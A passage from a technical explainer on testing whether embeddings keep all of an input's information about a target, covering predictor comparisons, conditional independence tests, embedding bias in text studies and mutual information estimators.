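The size of each predictor matters most. In *Your Probabilistic JEPA Is Secretly a Hidden Markov Model*, Huang (2026) advises giving the two predictors similar capacity, because otherwise an apparent gain may come from the second one's greater flexibility. But equal size does not guarantee equal excess, since a network that takes an image as input needs more parameters than one that takes 512 numbers. It is safer to tune each predictor separately and enlarge the first until its validation loss stops improving. Garg fits linear models, small neural networks and boosted decision trees to the same representation. If the test is whether the embedding works for one particular model, such as a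 clinic's logistic regression, the first predictor must stay in that family, and e₁ then includes whatever that model cannot extract.

The choice of penalty to keep a linear model from overfitting also matters. Shimizu (2026), in *Econometrics with Pre-Trained Embeddings for Unstructured Data*, advises against LASSO, which keeps a few coordinates and drops the rest. Network training can mix the coordinates of an embedding without changing the network's output, so which coordinates LASSO keeps is partly arbitrary. Shimizu recommends ridge regression, which shrinks all the coefficients a little, or a shallow neural network.

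Ridge regression can itself cause false alarms, according to *Embedding-Bias in Conditional Independence Testing* (Thams and Lundborg, 2026), which studies what goes wrong when a statistical test uses a text's embedding in place of the text. Their test predicts two quantities from the embedding and checks whether the prediction errors are correlated. In one simulation, the embedding had 1,152 numbers and kept everything relevant, so a correct test would have raised a false alarm 5 per cent of the time. With ridge regression and 10,000 texts, the false alarm rate was 73 per cent, because the ridge penalty left some of the embedding's information in the errors.

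Ordinary least squares has no penalty but needs many more items than coordinates. In another simulation, which applied it to an embedding of 384 numbers, the false-alarm rate should have been 5 per cent. It was 51 per cent with 500 texts, 22 per cent with 1,000, and 7 to 10 per cent with 2,000 or more. This test does not compare log-losses, but its false alarms, like a large e₁, occur because the regression does not extract everything the embedding contains.

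Calibration affects log-loss. If an event happens 95 per cent of the time and the predictor gives it a probability of 99 per cent, log-loss is 0.06 bits per item higher than it would be with the correct probability. That is five times the difference in the worked example. Neural networks are often overconfident. The tester can fit a temperature (the constant that divides a model's raw scores) for each predictor on the validation set, but should do so for both predictors or for neither.

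Warm-starting reduces the risk that the second predictor does worse than the first. The tester keeps the first predictor and adds to its output a correction that is calculated from X and Z and starts at zero. The two predictors therefore have the same loss at first, and training can stop as soon as the validation loss stops falling. However, the correction may also make better use of Z than the first predictor did, and the tester would then wrongly attribute that gain to X. Huang describes a remedy in which the tester fits another correction that receives only Z and counts only the improvement beyond that one.

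When labels are scarce, cross-fitting makes better use of them. The tester divides the items into, say, five parts, trains both predictors on four parts, scores them on the fifth, and repeats this until every item has a held-out loss. Thams and Lundborg use the same five parts for both of the regressions they compare and rescale the inputs using only the training parts. Ideally, the embedding is also fitted without the held-out inputs. The codes in *ISBC* do not meet this condition, because the method fits them to all the tweets, without labels, before testing.

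To check whether the two excesses still matter, the tester can repeat the comparison with, for example, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 training items and plot the average difference against sample size. If the difference keeps falling, the first predictor probably still needs more data, and part of the apparent loss is e₁. If the difference keeps rising, the second predictor is still learning to use X, and the true gap is probably larger than the latest figure. A flat curve is better evidence that the excesses no longer matter, although both predictors may have reached the limits of their model families.

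### When the input is too large to read directly

A few thousand labels are usually too few to train a good predictor from raw pixels or raw text. The usual solution is to turn X into another embedding, W, with a second pretrained network, and give the second predictor Z and W. Since W comes from X, it can add only what X adds, and it may miss some of that. Thams and Lundborg prove, for their squared-error measure of information loss, that the loss measured with a second embedding never exceeds the true loss, apart from estimation error. A tester should choose a different network from the one that produced Z, because two versions of the same network may omit the same details. Shimizu recommends choosing the pretrained network and the predictor together, based on their performance on unseen data from the task.

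Adding hundreds of numbers can make the test miss a real loss of information. Thams and Lundborg found this using posts from internet newsgroups and artificial targets, which they built so that a 384-number embedding of the post missed a known part of each target. About 11 per cent of the variance that the embedding left unexplained was predictable from the post, and a second embedding of 768 numbers contained all the missing information. Yet when they added the second embedding, the estimated loss was zero.

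The excess e₂, measured in squared error, explains this. Fitting d added coordinates by least squares on n items adds an error of about d/n of the unexplained variance. With 768 coordinates and 5,000 posts, this is about 15 per cent, more than the 11 per cent improvement available.

One remedy is to compress the information X carries about Y into a single number. The tester trains the strongest available model to predict Y from X, using data that the test does not use. The second predictor then receives Z and that model's prediction. Adding one number causes almost no extra error, so this approach can detect a loss that adding hundreds of numbers would hide. It can still miss whatever the strong model failed to learn.

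### Comparing the loss with what was available

The same embedding can lose different amounts of information on different data, because the input may predict the target better in some data than in others. Garg therefore places each score between a floor, set by how well a few simple inputs predict the target, and a ceiling, set by how well the full input predicts it.

In one of Garg's experiments, a transformer reads the results of several simulated scientific studies and estimates their common effect. To weight the studies properly, it has to infer how much their true effects differ. Garg trained probes to recover a quantity that depends on this hidden variation, first on data like the training data and then on data where sampling noise dominated. Because the data were simulated, Garg could calculate the floor and ceiling exactly. The scores are shares of variance explained.

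| Data | Floor | Probe on the hidden states | Ceiling | Share of the range recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like the training data | 0.01 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 78% |
| More sampling noise | 0.09 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 82% |

The distance to the ceiling fell from 0.18 to 0.07, so the representation lost less of what the input contained, even though the probe's score fell sharply. On real data, the tester has to estimate the ceiling with a model that reads X, and a weak model makes the estimate too low, which is e₂ again.

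### Controls

A negative result means little unless the test can detect a known loss. One control is to damage the embedding on purpose. Suppose that deleting 50 coordinates from Z raises the first predictor's log-loss by 0.05 bits. Adding X back to the damaged embedding should show a difference about 0.05 bits larger than for the intact one. If the difference is only 0.01 bits larger, the second predictor recovers a fifth of the known loss, and a difference near zero for the intact embedding is weak evidence that it kept everything. Thams and Lundborg planted losses for the same purpose, and the 768-number embedding failed the check.

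An artificial task can also provide this kind of control. Kleinman and colleagues trained networks on a task of reaching for whichever of two targets matches the main colour of a board of red and green squares. The targets swap colours at random, so the main colour alone does not determine whether to reach left or right. In a small network trained to give the direction, the last layer contained one bit of usable information about the direction and almost none about the colour. Adding the input back to that layer should therefore add about one bit of usable information about the colour and none about the direction.

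Another control is to refit the second predictor after replacing each item's X with the X of another item chosen at random, in both training and testing. The shuffled X cannot help predict Y, so if the second predictor still beats the first, the gain comes from extra parameters or extra training, and the first predictor was too weak. If it does much worse than the first, the added numbers cause overfitting, and e₂ is probably large with the real X too.

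The tester should also make sure that the target was not calculated from the same measurements that the second predictor receives. Garg had this problem when testing scGPT, a network pretrained on gene activity in single cells. The target depended on how much a gene's activity varies between cells, which can only be estimated from the cell counts, so a predictor given the raw counts could have repeated the calculation. Garg therefore split the cells at random, using one half to define the target and the other half as input for both scGPT and the predictor given the raw counts. Garg found that scGPT had only partly encoded the biological variation.

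### Does the previous state still help?

The test extends naturally to sequences. A predictive world model compresses everything it has observed so far into a current state and uses that state to predict what comes next. If the state contains everything relevant from the past, adding the previous state should not improve the prediction. Huang tried this on an artificial sequence of zeros and ones where the right answer is known.

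The next value depends on the last two. The probability that it is 1 is 0.10 after 0,0; 0.90 after 0,1; 0.80 after 1,0; and 0.20 after 1,1. Huang compared three ways to define the current state: the last value only, the last two values, and the last three. Both predictors were tables of frequencies, one looking up the current state and the other looking up the current and previous states together. Huang generated five sequences of 120,000 steps, filled in the tables from the first 70 per cent of each, and measured squared error on the rest.

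| Current state | Possible states | Information about the next value (bits) | Fall in squared error from adding the previous state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last value | 2 | 0.028 | 0.1139 |
| Last two values | 4 | 0.405 | −0.0000068 |
| Last three values | 8 | 0.405 | −0.000037 |

With two states, adding the previous state supplies exactly the missing value and lowers the error by 0.1139, close to the 0.1144 calculated from the true probabilities. With four or eight states, adding it does not lower the error. The test therefore does not distinguish between the four-state and eight-state versions, even though the latter stores an unnecessary value.

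The error decomposition predicts the tiny negative numbers. With four states, the first table has four probabilities to estimate and the second has eight. Each estimate adds an error of p(1 − p)/84,000, where 84,000 is the number of training steps. The four extra probabilities add about 0.000006 in total, close to the 0.0000068 that Huang measured.

Huang warns that an improvement from adding the past is evidence that the state lacks something, but no improvement means only that this test did not find anything. One reason is that squared error responds only to changes in the average. If the past affects the spread of the next value but not its average, log-loss can show this but squared error will not.

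The test can also miss information that was never recorded if it adds back an earlier state instead of the earlier observations. If a driving program never records the colour of the traffic lights, its previous state does not contain the colour either, so adding that state changes nothing, while adding the raw observations would reveal the omission.

### Testing text embeddings against the text

Thams and Lundborg also found a way to compare a pretrained embedding with the original text without training any model to read the text. For each of 3,000 newsgroup posts, they had Qwen3-1.7B, a small open language model, write a reader's comment and, in a separate call, a newsletter summary, and then scored the sentiment of both. Since the model wrote the two texts independently, only the post connects them. An embedding that keeps all the post's information about either score should therefore account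 for the whole correlation between the scores.

The correlation was 0.516 before any adjustment. After adjusting for the post's embedding, it was still 0.215 with a 384-dimensional encoder and 0.232 with a 768-dimensional one. Adjusting instead for averaged hidden states from the language model that wrote the texts left a correlation of about the same size.

To measure how much the embeddings had missed, Thams and Lundborg had the model write 20 comments and 20 summaries for every post, 120,000 texts in all. Two comments on the same post share only what the post determines, so the covariance between their scores across posts equals the variance that the post explains. Asking several people to label the same item serves the same purpose. The amount missed is that variance minus the part that a regression on the embedding can explain.

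For the 384-number encoder, the leftover correlation calculated from these repeated texts was 0.218. For each of the two scores, the post itself would explain some share of the variance that the embedding leaves unexplained. The leftover correlation equals the geometric mean of these two shares multiplied by the correlation between the parts of the scores that the embedding missed. The missed parts had a correlation between 0.64 and 0.72 across the embeddings, so the geometric mean is between 0.30 and 0.34. Roughly a third of what looked like noise was therefore predictable from the text.

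Real data sometimes already contain such repeats. Thams and Lundborg studied 49,050 replies to 18,743 comments in an online debate forum, where many comments had several replies. To test, for instance, whether more polite replies received more votes, they compared replies to the same comment, which held the comment fixed without having to represent it. When they instead adjusted for the comment's embedding, the correlations stayed close to their unadjusted values because the embedding did not fully capture the comment's effect.

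Repeated outcomes remove e₂, because no model has to learn from the raw text, but e₁ remains. Thams and Lundborg suggest that the language model's own states may have given a poor result because averaging them over all the tokens discarded information, or because 3,000 posts were too few for the regression to extract the information that remained.

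## Testing directly for conditional independence

The paired comparison in the last section gives a number of bits with an unknown error, e₁ − e₂. Statisticians can also test for sufficiency more directly. An embedding Z is sufficient exactly when Y and X are independent given Z, so a tester can take this independence as the null hypothesis, a claim that a test either rejects or does not reject. A rejection is evidence that the embedding has lost something about Y. A false alarm is the rejection of a sufficient embedding, and a test's power is the probability that it rejects an insufficient one. Most testers accept a false alarm rate of 5 per cent.

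The test is easy when the embedding has only a few codes. In the four-input example, embedding B gives x₂ and x₃ the same code, "middle", although Y = 1 for 55 per cent of x₂ cases and 45 per cent of x₃ cases. The tester compares these two rates among the middle cases. Shuffling the Y values among these cases removes any link with X, so repeated shuffles show how large a difference chance alone produces. About 1,600 labelled cases give an 80 per cent chance of detecting B's loss of 0.0036 bits, and fewer than 100 are enough for A's loss of 0.172 bits.

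Most embeddings, however, are long lists of continuous numbers, so no two cases have the same code. A test has to combine cases whose codes are only similar.

### Counting cases in cells

Györfi and colleagues do this by dividing the data into cells. They rescale every coordinate of X, Y and Z to lie between 0 and 1 and cut each into intervals of width h. Write P(a,b,c) for the share of cases with the input in cell a, the target in cell b and the code in cell c. Their statistic is

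L = Σ |P(a,b,c) − P(a,c)·P(b,c)/P(c)|, summed over all cells.

If X and Y are unrelated among the cases in c, the two terms are nearly equal and L is small. The test rejects sufficiency when L reaches the threshold

t = c₁·[√(m·m′·m″/n) + √(m′·m″/n) + √(m·m″/n) + √(m″/n)] + h·ln n

where n is the number of cases, m, m′ and m″ are the numbers of cells for X, Y and Z, and c₁ is a constant above 1.177. The square roots allow for chance, and the last term allows for differences between codes in the same cell.

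In the four-input example, each code can have its own cell, so the last term is unnecessary. With the true probabilities, L is 0.4 for embedding A and 0.05 for B. Setting c₁ to 2.5 keeps the proved limit on false alarms at about 3 per cent or lower. The threshold then falls below A's value at about 4,100 cases and below B's at about 390,000. The shuffling test needed only about 1,600 cases to detect B's loss, so this test needs far more data in exchange for being more general.

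Györfi and colleagues proved that the test is strongly consistent, meaning that with probability one it makes only finitely many errors as the sample grows. The cells must shrink, but slowly enough that n·h^(d+1+d′) grows without limit, where d and d′ are the numbers of coordinates in X and Z. The theorem does not give the sample size at which the last error occurs. The limit on false alarms applies only from a sample size of e^C, where C measures how abruptly the data change from one code to the next, and the tester does not know C. The guarantee starts at about 22,000 cases if C is 10, and at about 485 million if C is 20.

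The theorem also needs a smoothness condition. Suppose one cell contains both mild and severe cases of a disease, and severe cases have darker scans and worse outcomes. Scan and outcome are then correlated within the cell, even if the embedding records severity exactly and the scan adds no further information about the outcome. To exclude this, Györfi and colleagues assume that the distribution of inputs changes gradually with the code. In the simplest version, the total variation distance between the input distributions for two codes is at most a constant times the distance between the codes.

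A continuous embedding computed without noise cannot meet this condition, because each input has exactly one code. Two different codes therefore never share an input, and the total variation distance between their input distributions is 1 however close the codes are. The condition can hold if the embedding has finitely many codes, because small enough cells separate them. For continuous codes, one can instead assume that the probabilities of Y change gradually with the code. This also prevents false links between X and Y, because a cell creates one only if both vary with the code inside it.

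The number of cells is a bigger obstacle. With two intervals per coordinate, an input of ten numbers, an embedding of two and a single Y give 2¹³ = 8,192 cells. L can never exceed 2, and with fewer than about 2,800 cases the first term of the threshold alone is above 2, so the test could not reject any embedding. An embedding of 384 numbers has about 4 × 10¹¹⁵ cells by itself, so the test would pass every such embedding, even one that kept no information.

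### Why no test works for every distribution

Some condition of this kind is unavoidable. Shah and Peters (2018) proved this for continuous Z in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*. If a test gives false alarms at most 5 per cent of the time for every distribution in which X and Y are independent given Z, then its power is at most 5 per cent against every distribution in which they are not. Rejecting one embedding in twenty at random, without looking at the data, would do as well. The result holds for any sample size, even if all the variables are restricted to a bounded range.

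The proof encodes X in the last digits of Z. For example, if a case has the code 0.427100 and its input is the third of four possible inputs, its new code is 0.4271003. The codes for all other cases change in the same way. No code moves by more than a millionth, but each new code identifies its input exactly. X therefore adds nothing to the new Z, so the null hypothesis is true. A test that rejects with the old codes will almost always reject with the new ones too, which is a false alarm. A test that avoids false alarms in every such case must therefore also miss the real loss in the old codes.

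A test could examine the seventh decimal place, so Shah and Peters consider many ways of hiding X and show that every test fails against at least one of them. Testing ordinary independence doesn't have this difficulty, because shuffling Y across all the cases always shows what chance would produce.

The theorem assumes that X, Y and Z have a joint density, which an input and its noise-free code do not have. The trick still works in most cases, because one can usually change the input very slightly so that the last digits of its code encode the input. Thams and Lundborg likewise conclude from the theorem that data cannot establish whether an embedding is sufficient.

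Every usable test makes an assumption that rules out hidden digits. If the code can take only a few values, it has no room for them. Assuming smoothness also rules them out, because hidden digits would make neighbouring codes stand for unrelated inputs. In a simulation, the tester may know the distribution of Y given Z and not have to learn it from data. The tester can also assume that a regression learns how X and Y depend on Z quickly enough, as Shah and Peters do in their own test. Testing only for what a fixed family of predictors can extract avoids the problem too. A clinic's logistic regression, for example, could not use information in the seventh decimal place.

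### Correlating the residuals

The test by Shah and Peters uses a single number U taken from the input, such as the width of a shadow on a chest X-ray. It works as follows:

1. Fit one regression that predicts U from Z and another that predicts Y from Z.
2. For each case, multiply the two residuals, the differences between the actual and the predicted values.
3. Divide the average of these products by their standard deviation and multiply by √n. The result is T, the generalised covariance measure.
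4. Reject sufficiency if T is above 1.96 or below −1.96.

If Z is sufficient, U gives no further information about Y once Z is known, so the residuals are uncorrelated and T approximately follows a standard normal distribution. Suppose the products of the residuals for 10,000 X-rays have a mean of 0.012 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Then T = 100 × 0.012/0.5 = 2.4, and the test rejects the hypothesis that Z is sufficient.

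The regressions need not be very accurate, because their errors affect T mainly through their product. If the residual products have a standard deviation of 1, this product can shift T by at most √n times the square root of the product of the two mean squared estimation errors. With 10,000 cases and a mean squared error of 0.01 in each regression, the shift can reach 1, which raises the false alarm rate from 5 to 17 per cent. If one regression's error falls to 0.0001, the largest shift is 0.1 and the false alarm rate stays close to 5 per cent. By contrast, the first predictor's full excess e₁ enters the paired comparison.

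Shah and Peters usually advise fitting the regressions on the same cases the test uses, because the errors on those cases tend to be smaller. Thams and Lundborg prefer cross-fitting, which lets them work out how the statistic behaves when the embedding is insufficient.

This test detects only a correlation that remains after averaging over all the codes. If Y rises with U for half of the codes and falls with it for the other half, the products of the residuals cancel. The test also misses a loss if U affects the spread of Y but not its average. Testing for any dependence between the residuals, however, causes false alarms, as Shah and Peters show. Suppose that the code is a noise level z, and that U and Y are each z times an independent random number. U and Y are independent given z, but their residuals tend to be large together because both grow with z.

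A better remedy is to try several functions of the input and use the largest |T|, with a higher threshold to allow for the number of attempts. Shah and Peters find the threshold by simulating correlated normal variables with the same correlations as the residual products. Their result requires the tester to choose the functions before seeing the data. The projected covariance measure, a later test by Anton Lundborg, Ilmun Kim, Shah and Richard Samworth, uses half of the data to learn a promising function and tests it on the other half. It detects any effect of X on the average of Y. When Y is a class label, this covers every kind of information loss about Y, because the averages of the class indicators are the class probabilities.

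### Kernel and resampling tests

Kernel tests check many functions of X and Y at once. X and Y are independent given Z exactly when the residuals of every function of X and Z are uncorrelated with the residuals of every function of Y and Z. A kernel, which is a formula for the similarity of two items, lets a program cover an infinite family of functions without listing them.

The program must then regress this whole family on Z, which takes a lot of data. *Practical Kernel Tests of Conditional Independence* (2024) explains that these regressions converge slowly and that their errors cause false alarms. *On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (2025) shows that if the regression errors stay the same while the number of held-out test cases grows, the statistic will eventually exceed its threshold even when the null hypothesis is true. A tester who adds test cases must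 therefore also improve the regressions.

Resampling tests work with any statistic, including the average difference from the paired comparison. If the tester knows the distribution of Y given Z, they can draw an artificial Y for every case from that distribution, recalculate the statistic, and repeat this 999 times. The artificial labels contain no information from X beyond what is in Z. If only 9 of the 999 artificial statistics are at least as large as the real one, the p-value is (9 + 1)/1,000 = 0.01, and the test rejects conditional independence at the 5 per cent level.

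Outside simulations, the tester must estimate the distribution of Y given Z, usually with the same kind of predictor as in the paired comparison. A poor predictor produces unrealistic labels, which can make the real data look unusual even when the embedding is sufficient. A related method shuffles Y among cases with similar codes. This works well if similar codes imply nearly the same distribution of Y, but in hundreds of dimensions even the nearest codes may be far apart.

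According to *Practical Kernel Tests of Conditional Independence*, simple tests control false alarms well, while richer tests can detect more kinds of dependence but control false alarms poorly in finite samples. For a classification task with a long embedding, the projected covariance measure seems the most practical of the tests described here, because it can in principle detect any kind of information loss and relies on ordinary regressions that the tester can check.

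### When an embedding stands in for a text

Researchers often test whether two variables are independent given a text, using the text's embedding in place of the text. If the embedding is insufficient, the test can reject independence even when the variables are independent given the text. Two papers from autumn 2026 study this problem and show how much an insufficient embedding harms the test.

*Embedded Conditional Independence Tests for Large Language Model Generated Text* (Simnacher, Keilbar and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a language model's summary of a speech reveals the speaker's party or gender beyond what the speech reveals. This can happen if the model saw the speeches during training and remembers who gave them. Suppose X is the speech, Z is its embedding, U is an embedding of the summary and V is the party. The question is when independence of U and V given X implies their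 independence given Z.

Simnacher and colleagues proved that it is enough for Z to keep either all the speech's information about V or all its information about U. If the test concerns only the average of V, Z just has to give the same prediction of that average as the speech does.

The converse can fail. If the embedding contained the speaker's party, the summary could not add any information about party, and the test would miss a summary that reveals more about it than the speech does. Simnacher and colleagues show that the two hypotheses are equivalent if Z keeps all the information in the speech about U and V jointly. They consider such exact sufficiency implausible for a learned embedding. In practice, the lost information needs to be small compared with 1/√n.

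They checked this with real speeches from the German Parliament and their summaries, using artificial values of V. In one set of simulations, V had two possible values and depended on the speech only through 32 numbers from an embedding model called Qwen. When the test used those numbers, alone or with others, it gave false alarms in at most 12 per cent of runs with 10,000 speeches. When it used three other embeddings instead, the false-alarm rate was 6 per cent with 1,000 speeches, 48 per cent with 5,000 and 86 per cent with 10,000. Each figure comes from 50 runs, so it could be off by several percentage points.

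A small, constant bias would produce this pattern. If the embedding leaves a false correlation of 0.03, the expected test statistic is 0.03·√n, or 0.9, 2.1 and 3.0 at the three sample sizes. A test with a cut-off of 1.96 would reject 16, 56 and 85 per cent of the time. Adding a fourth embedding, trained to predict V, lowered the false alarm rate at 10,000 speeches from 86 to 38 per cent. But when Simnacher and colleagues generated V from a different model's embedding, omitting that embedding made little difference for two or more classes, and no false alarm rate exceeded about 13 per cent.

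Simnacher and colleagues tested about 54,000 speeches for party and 51,000 for gender, using summaries from Gemma 4 and another language model. All 16 tests rejected conditional independence. With four general-purpose embeddings of the speeches, the statistic for gender was 24.7 for the Gemma 4 summaries. It fell to 4.2 after they added representations trained to predict gender. Much of the apparent dependence had therefore come from the first set of embeddings, which did not retain everything the speeches said about gender. A statistic of 4.2 is still far above chance, but they could not rule out that the richer set also misses something. They also mention other possible causes, including inaccurate regressions, embedding models trained on the speeches, and speakers who appear many times in the data.

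### How large the bias is

Thams and Lundborg derived the size of this bias for tests that correlate residuals. Let U and V now be single numbers that are independent given the text X. The residual of U after regression on the embedding Z has two parts:

U − E[U|Z] = (U − E[U|X]) + (E[U|X] − E[U|Z])

The first part is noise that even the full text does not explain. The second is what the text explains and the embedding misses. V splits in the same way. The noise in U is uncorrelated with both parts of V's residual, and the noise in V with both parts of U's. Any correlation between the residuals therefore comes from the missed parts. Let R²_U be the share of U's residual variance that the missed part accounts for, define R²_V likewise, and let λ be the correlation between the two missed parts. Then

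|correlation of the residuals| = |λ| × √(R²_U × R²_V)

For example, suppose the full text would explain 9 per cent of the variance that the embedding leaves unexplained in U, and 16 per cent of what it leaves unexplained in V. If the parts that the embedding misses have a correlation of 0.5, the false correlation is 0.5 × √(0.09 × 0.16) = 0.06. With 1,000 cases the expected statistic is about 1.9, and the test rejects roughly half the time. With 10,000 cases it is 6, and the test almost always rejects, although U and V are unrelated given the text.

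The bias is zero if the embedding captures everything about the average of U or of V, or if the parts it misses are uncorrelated. For example, an embedding can lose a post's tone, which affects U, and its length, which affects V, without biasing this test if tone and length are unrelated given the embedding. Passing such a test therefore does not show that the embedding is sufficient.

If λ is unknown, one can assume the worst value, 1. Suppose an analyst believes that, for both variables, predictions from the embedding have a squared error at most 10 per cent larger than that of the best predictions from the text. Each R² is then at most 1 − 1/1.1 = 0.091, and so is the bias. If the observed correlation is 0.12 with a standard error of 0.02, an ordinary test rejects with a statistic of 6. Allowing for the possible bias reduces the statistic to (0.12 − 0.091)/0.02 = 1.45, with a p-value of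 about 0.07, so the test no longer rejects at the 5 per cent level.

Thams and Lundborg tried this on the independently written comments and summaries from the last section, for which the null hypothesis holds exactly. The ordinary test gave false alarms with every embedding. They used the repeated texts to calculate R²_U, R²_V and λ, and the formula predicted the average false correlation to within 0.006 for every embedding.

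A test that allowed for the true bias gave about the right number of false alarms and detected almost as many real effects as a test that conditioned on the post itself. Assuming λ = 1 removed the false alarms, but the test then detected only the strongest effects. With half that allowance, it gave false alarms almost as often as the ordinary test. An analyst without repeated texts has to guess the allowance.

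The bias can also hide part of a real relationship. In the online debate forum, the correlation between a reply's politeness and its votes was 0.094 among replies to the same comment. When Thams and Lundborg instead adjusted for various embeddings of the comment, the correlation was between 0.062 and 0.072.

### Why a richer model can refute sufficiency but not confirm it

A second embedding, W, of the same text can reveal information that Z has lost but, apart from estimation error, cannot overstate the loss. If W explains 4 per cent of the variance in U that Z leaves unexplained, the text explains at least 4 per cent of it, and Z is insufficient. The gender statistic fell after Simnacher and colleagues added trained representations, which is this kind of evidence.

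Even if W explains none of the remaining variance, the text could still explain any share of it. Suppose that Y is 1 whenever a text has an even number of words. The text determines Y, but several embeddings and a large network trained on a few thousand examples might all fail to predict it. Each failure rules out only the functions that the model could learn from those data. In Thams and Lundborg's experiments, richer embeddings detected almost none of the loss that the repeated texts had revealed.

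To confirm sufficiency, the tester needs an upper limit on what the text explains, which repeated outcomes can provide. Suppose that U has a variance of 1 and that two independently written comments on the same post have a covariance of 0.40. The post then explains 40 per cent of the variance. If a regression on the embedding explains 25 per cent, the embedding misses at most 15 per cent, or a fifth of the 75 per cent left unexplained. A better regression could only lower that figure. If the embedding explained 39 or 40 per cent, the tester would have good evidence that it loses almost nothing about the average of U, but the test would not show whether it loses information about the spread of U.

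## Estimating mutual information from samples

A test based on log-loss needs a predictor that assigns a probability to each outcome. This is easy when Y is a diagnosis, but harder when Y is the next minute of a heart recording, the caption of a photograph or a page of translated text. Mutual information estimators are meant for such targets. They estimate I(X;Y) from a sample of pairs (x, y), and I(Z;Y) when the embeddings replace the inputs.

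With a few classes, a classifier is the better tool. The class frequencies already give H(Y), and a general estimator ignores this head start.

One can also model the input for each class. In *Mutual Information in High-Dimensional Neural Coding*, Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) did this for 8,991 neurons in a mouse's visual cortex while it saw one of 32 striped patterns. They assumed that the neurons fire independently once the pattern is fixed, so the probability of a whole response is a product of single-neuron probabilities. To estimate the mutual information, they simulated responses from this model and averaged log₂[P(response | pattern)/P(response)]. On average, 63 neurons were enough to halve the uncertainty about the pattern, and 613 came within 1 per cent of the maximum of 5 bits. For neurons in a salamander's retina, however, the model missed strong correlations. The coordinates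 of an embedding are usually correlated too, and a classifier does not have to assume that they are independent.

If Y is continuous, its entropy depends on a density and on the units. Recording a length in centimetres instead of metres adds log₂ 100 = 6.64 bits. The units cancel in the information gap, H(Y|Z) − H(Y|X,Z), so when Y is a single number, such as blood pressure, the tester can still compare two predictors item by item. Each predictor outputs a density for Y, and its log-loss is minus the logarithm of that density at the true value. The tester needs general estimators when Y has too many coordinates for this comparison, or when the goal is to estimate the total information and not only the gap.

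### Counting neighbours

The most widely used classical estimator is KSG, which Alexander Kraskov, Harald Stögbauer and Peter Grassberger published in 2004. For each pair, the program finds the distance to the k-th nearest other pair, where the distance between two pairs is the larger of their distance in x and their distance in y. It then counts how many items lie within that distance in x alone (n_x) and in y alone (n_y). With N pairs, the estimate in nats is

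I(X;Y) ≈ ψ(k) + ψ(N) − average of [ψ(n_x + 1) + ψ(n_y + 1)]

where ψ is the digamma function, which is close to the natural logarithm for large numbers. Suppose that N = 10,000, k = 3 and both counts are 99 for every pair. The estimate is 0.92 + 9.21 − 4.60 − 4.60 = 0.93 nats, or 1.35 bits. If X and Y were unrelated, reaching the third neighbour would take a wider distance, the counts would typically be about 160, and the estimate would be close to zero.

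KSG needs no training and assumes only that the density hardly changes between a point and its neighbours. This assumption can fail in many dimensions, where even the nearest neighbour is far away. Abdelaleem and colleagues give a rough rule that accurate estimation takes many more than (A/a)^K samples, where A is the range of each coordinate, a is the size of the details in the density, and K is the number of coordinates in X and Y together. With A/a = 4, (A/a)^K is about a million for ten coordinates and a trillion for twenty.

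### Critics

A second family of estimators trains a network, called a critic, to tell genuine pairs from mismatched ones, in which y comes from a different item. The critic gives each pair a score T(x, y), and the Donsker–Varadhan formula turns the scores into a lower bound:

I(X;Y) ≥ E_genuine[T(x,y)] − ln E_mismatched[e^T(x,y)]

The bound is exact when T is the logarithm of the ratio P(x,y)/(P(x)P(y)). The first term is then the mutual information by definition, and the second is zero because the average of this ratio over mismatched pairs is 1. The estimator MINE (2018) trains a network to maximize the right-hand side.

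The second term is hard to estimate. If X and Y share 8 bits, a typical genuine pair has a ratio of around 256, and the average over mismatched pairs depends on the few that look genuine. A batch may contain none of these, which makes the estimate too high. Three other estimators address this problem.

NWJ, named after XuanLong Nguyen, Martin Wainwright and Michael Jordan, replaces the logarithm with a straight line that is never below it, since ln m ≤ m/e for every positive m:

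I(X;Y) ≥ E_genuine[T] − E_mismatched[e^(T−1)]

A sample average is an unbiased estimate of the true average, but its logarithm is a biased estimate of the logarithm of the true average. A bound that uses only plain averages avoids this bias, but it is looser for any critic that is not perfect.

SMILE keeps the Donsker–Varadhan formula but clips the scores in the second term, for example to between −5 and 5. The exponentiated score of any mismatched pair is then at most e⁵ ≈ 148. Clipping makes the estimate less variable but removes the guarantee that it stays below the true mutual information.

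InfoNCE takes a batch of N genuine pairs and asks the critic to find the partner of each x among all N values of y:

I(X;Y) ≥ average over i of ln [ e^T(xᵢ,yᵢ) / ( (1/N) Σⱼ e^T(xᵢ,yⱼ) ) ]

The InfoNCE estimate equals ln N minus the log-loss of a classifier with N equally likely classes, so it has the same form as the bound from a probe. Log-loss cannot be negative, so the estimate cannot exceed ln N. With a batch of N = 128, it is at most 7 bits, however much information the variables share.

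The critic can be one network that reads x and y together (a joint critic) or two networks, one for x and one for y, whose outputs are combined by a dot product. Abdelaleem and colleagues call the second kind separable. For a batch of 128, InfoNCE with a joint critic runs the network on 16,384 pairs, while a separable critic processes 128 inputs and 128 targets and then scores the pairs with a fast matrix multiplication.

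### Modelling the distributions

Mutual information is also a difference of entropies:

I(X;Y) = h(X) + h(Y) − h(X,Y)

One can fit a density model to each of the three distributions (X, Y and the pair) and use its log-loss in place of the entropy. As in the paired comparison, each log-loss includes an excess, so the result is I(X;Y) plus the first two excesses minus the third, which can be too high or too low. Eerikinharju, Tuononen and Hautamäki (2026), in *NMINE*, compute a similar difference by training three critics to measure how far the joint distribution and each separate one are from a uniform distribution over a box, then subtracting the two separate values from the joint one. They note that the result is not a bound, and they tested it only on Gaussian data with one to eight dimensions.

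Normalizing flows reduce the problem of mismatched excesses. A flow is a network that one can run backwards, trained to turn data into a standard bell curve. A one-to-one recoding of X or of Y leaves mutual information unchanged, so one can apply a separate flow to each. If the results also have a joint bell-curve distribution, then

I(X;Y) = −½ Σ ln(1 − ρᵢ²)

where the ρᵢ are the canonical correlations, the correlations between matched directions in the two variables. A single pair of directions with ρ = 0.65 contributes 0.4 bits.

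Two variables can each be Gaussian without being jointly Gaussian. Their copula is what remains after standardising the distribution of each variable separately, and it holds all of the dependence between them. Chen, Ou and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Mutual Information Estimation with Vector Copulas*, prove that the mutual information is minus the entropy of the copula. They model the separate variables with flows and the dependence with a mixture of Gaussian copulas. They double the number of mixture components until the likelihood of held-out data stops improving, so a small sample gets a simple model. A drawback of flows for long inputs is that they keep every dimension, so an image with 3,072 numbers remains a problem in 3,072 dimensions.

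### Diffusion models

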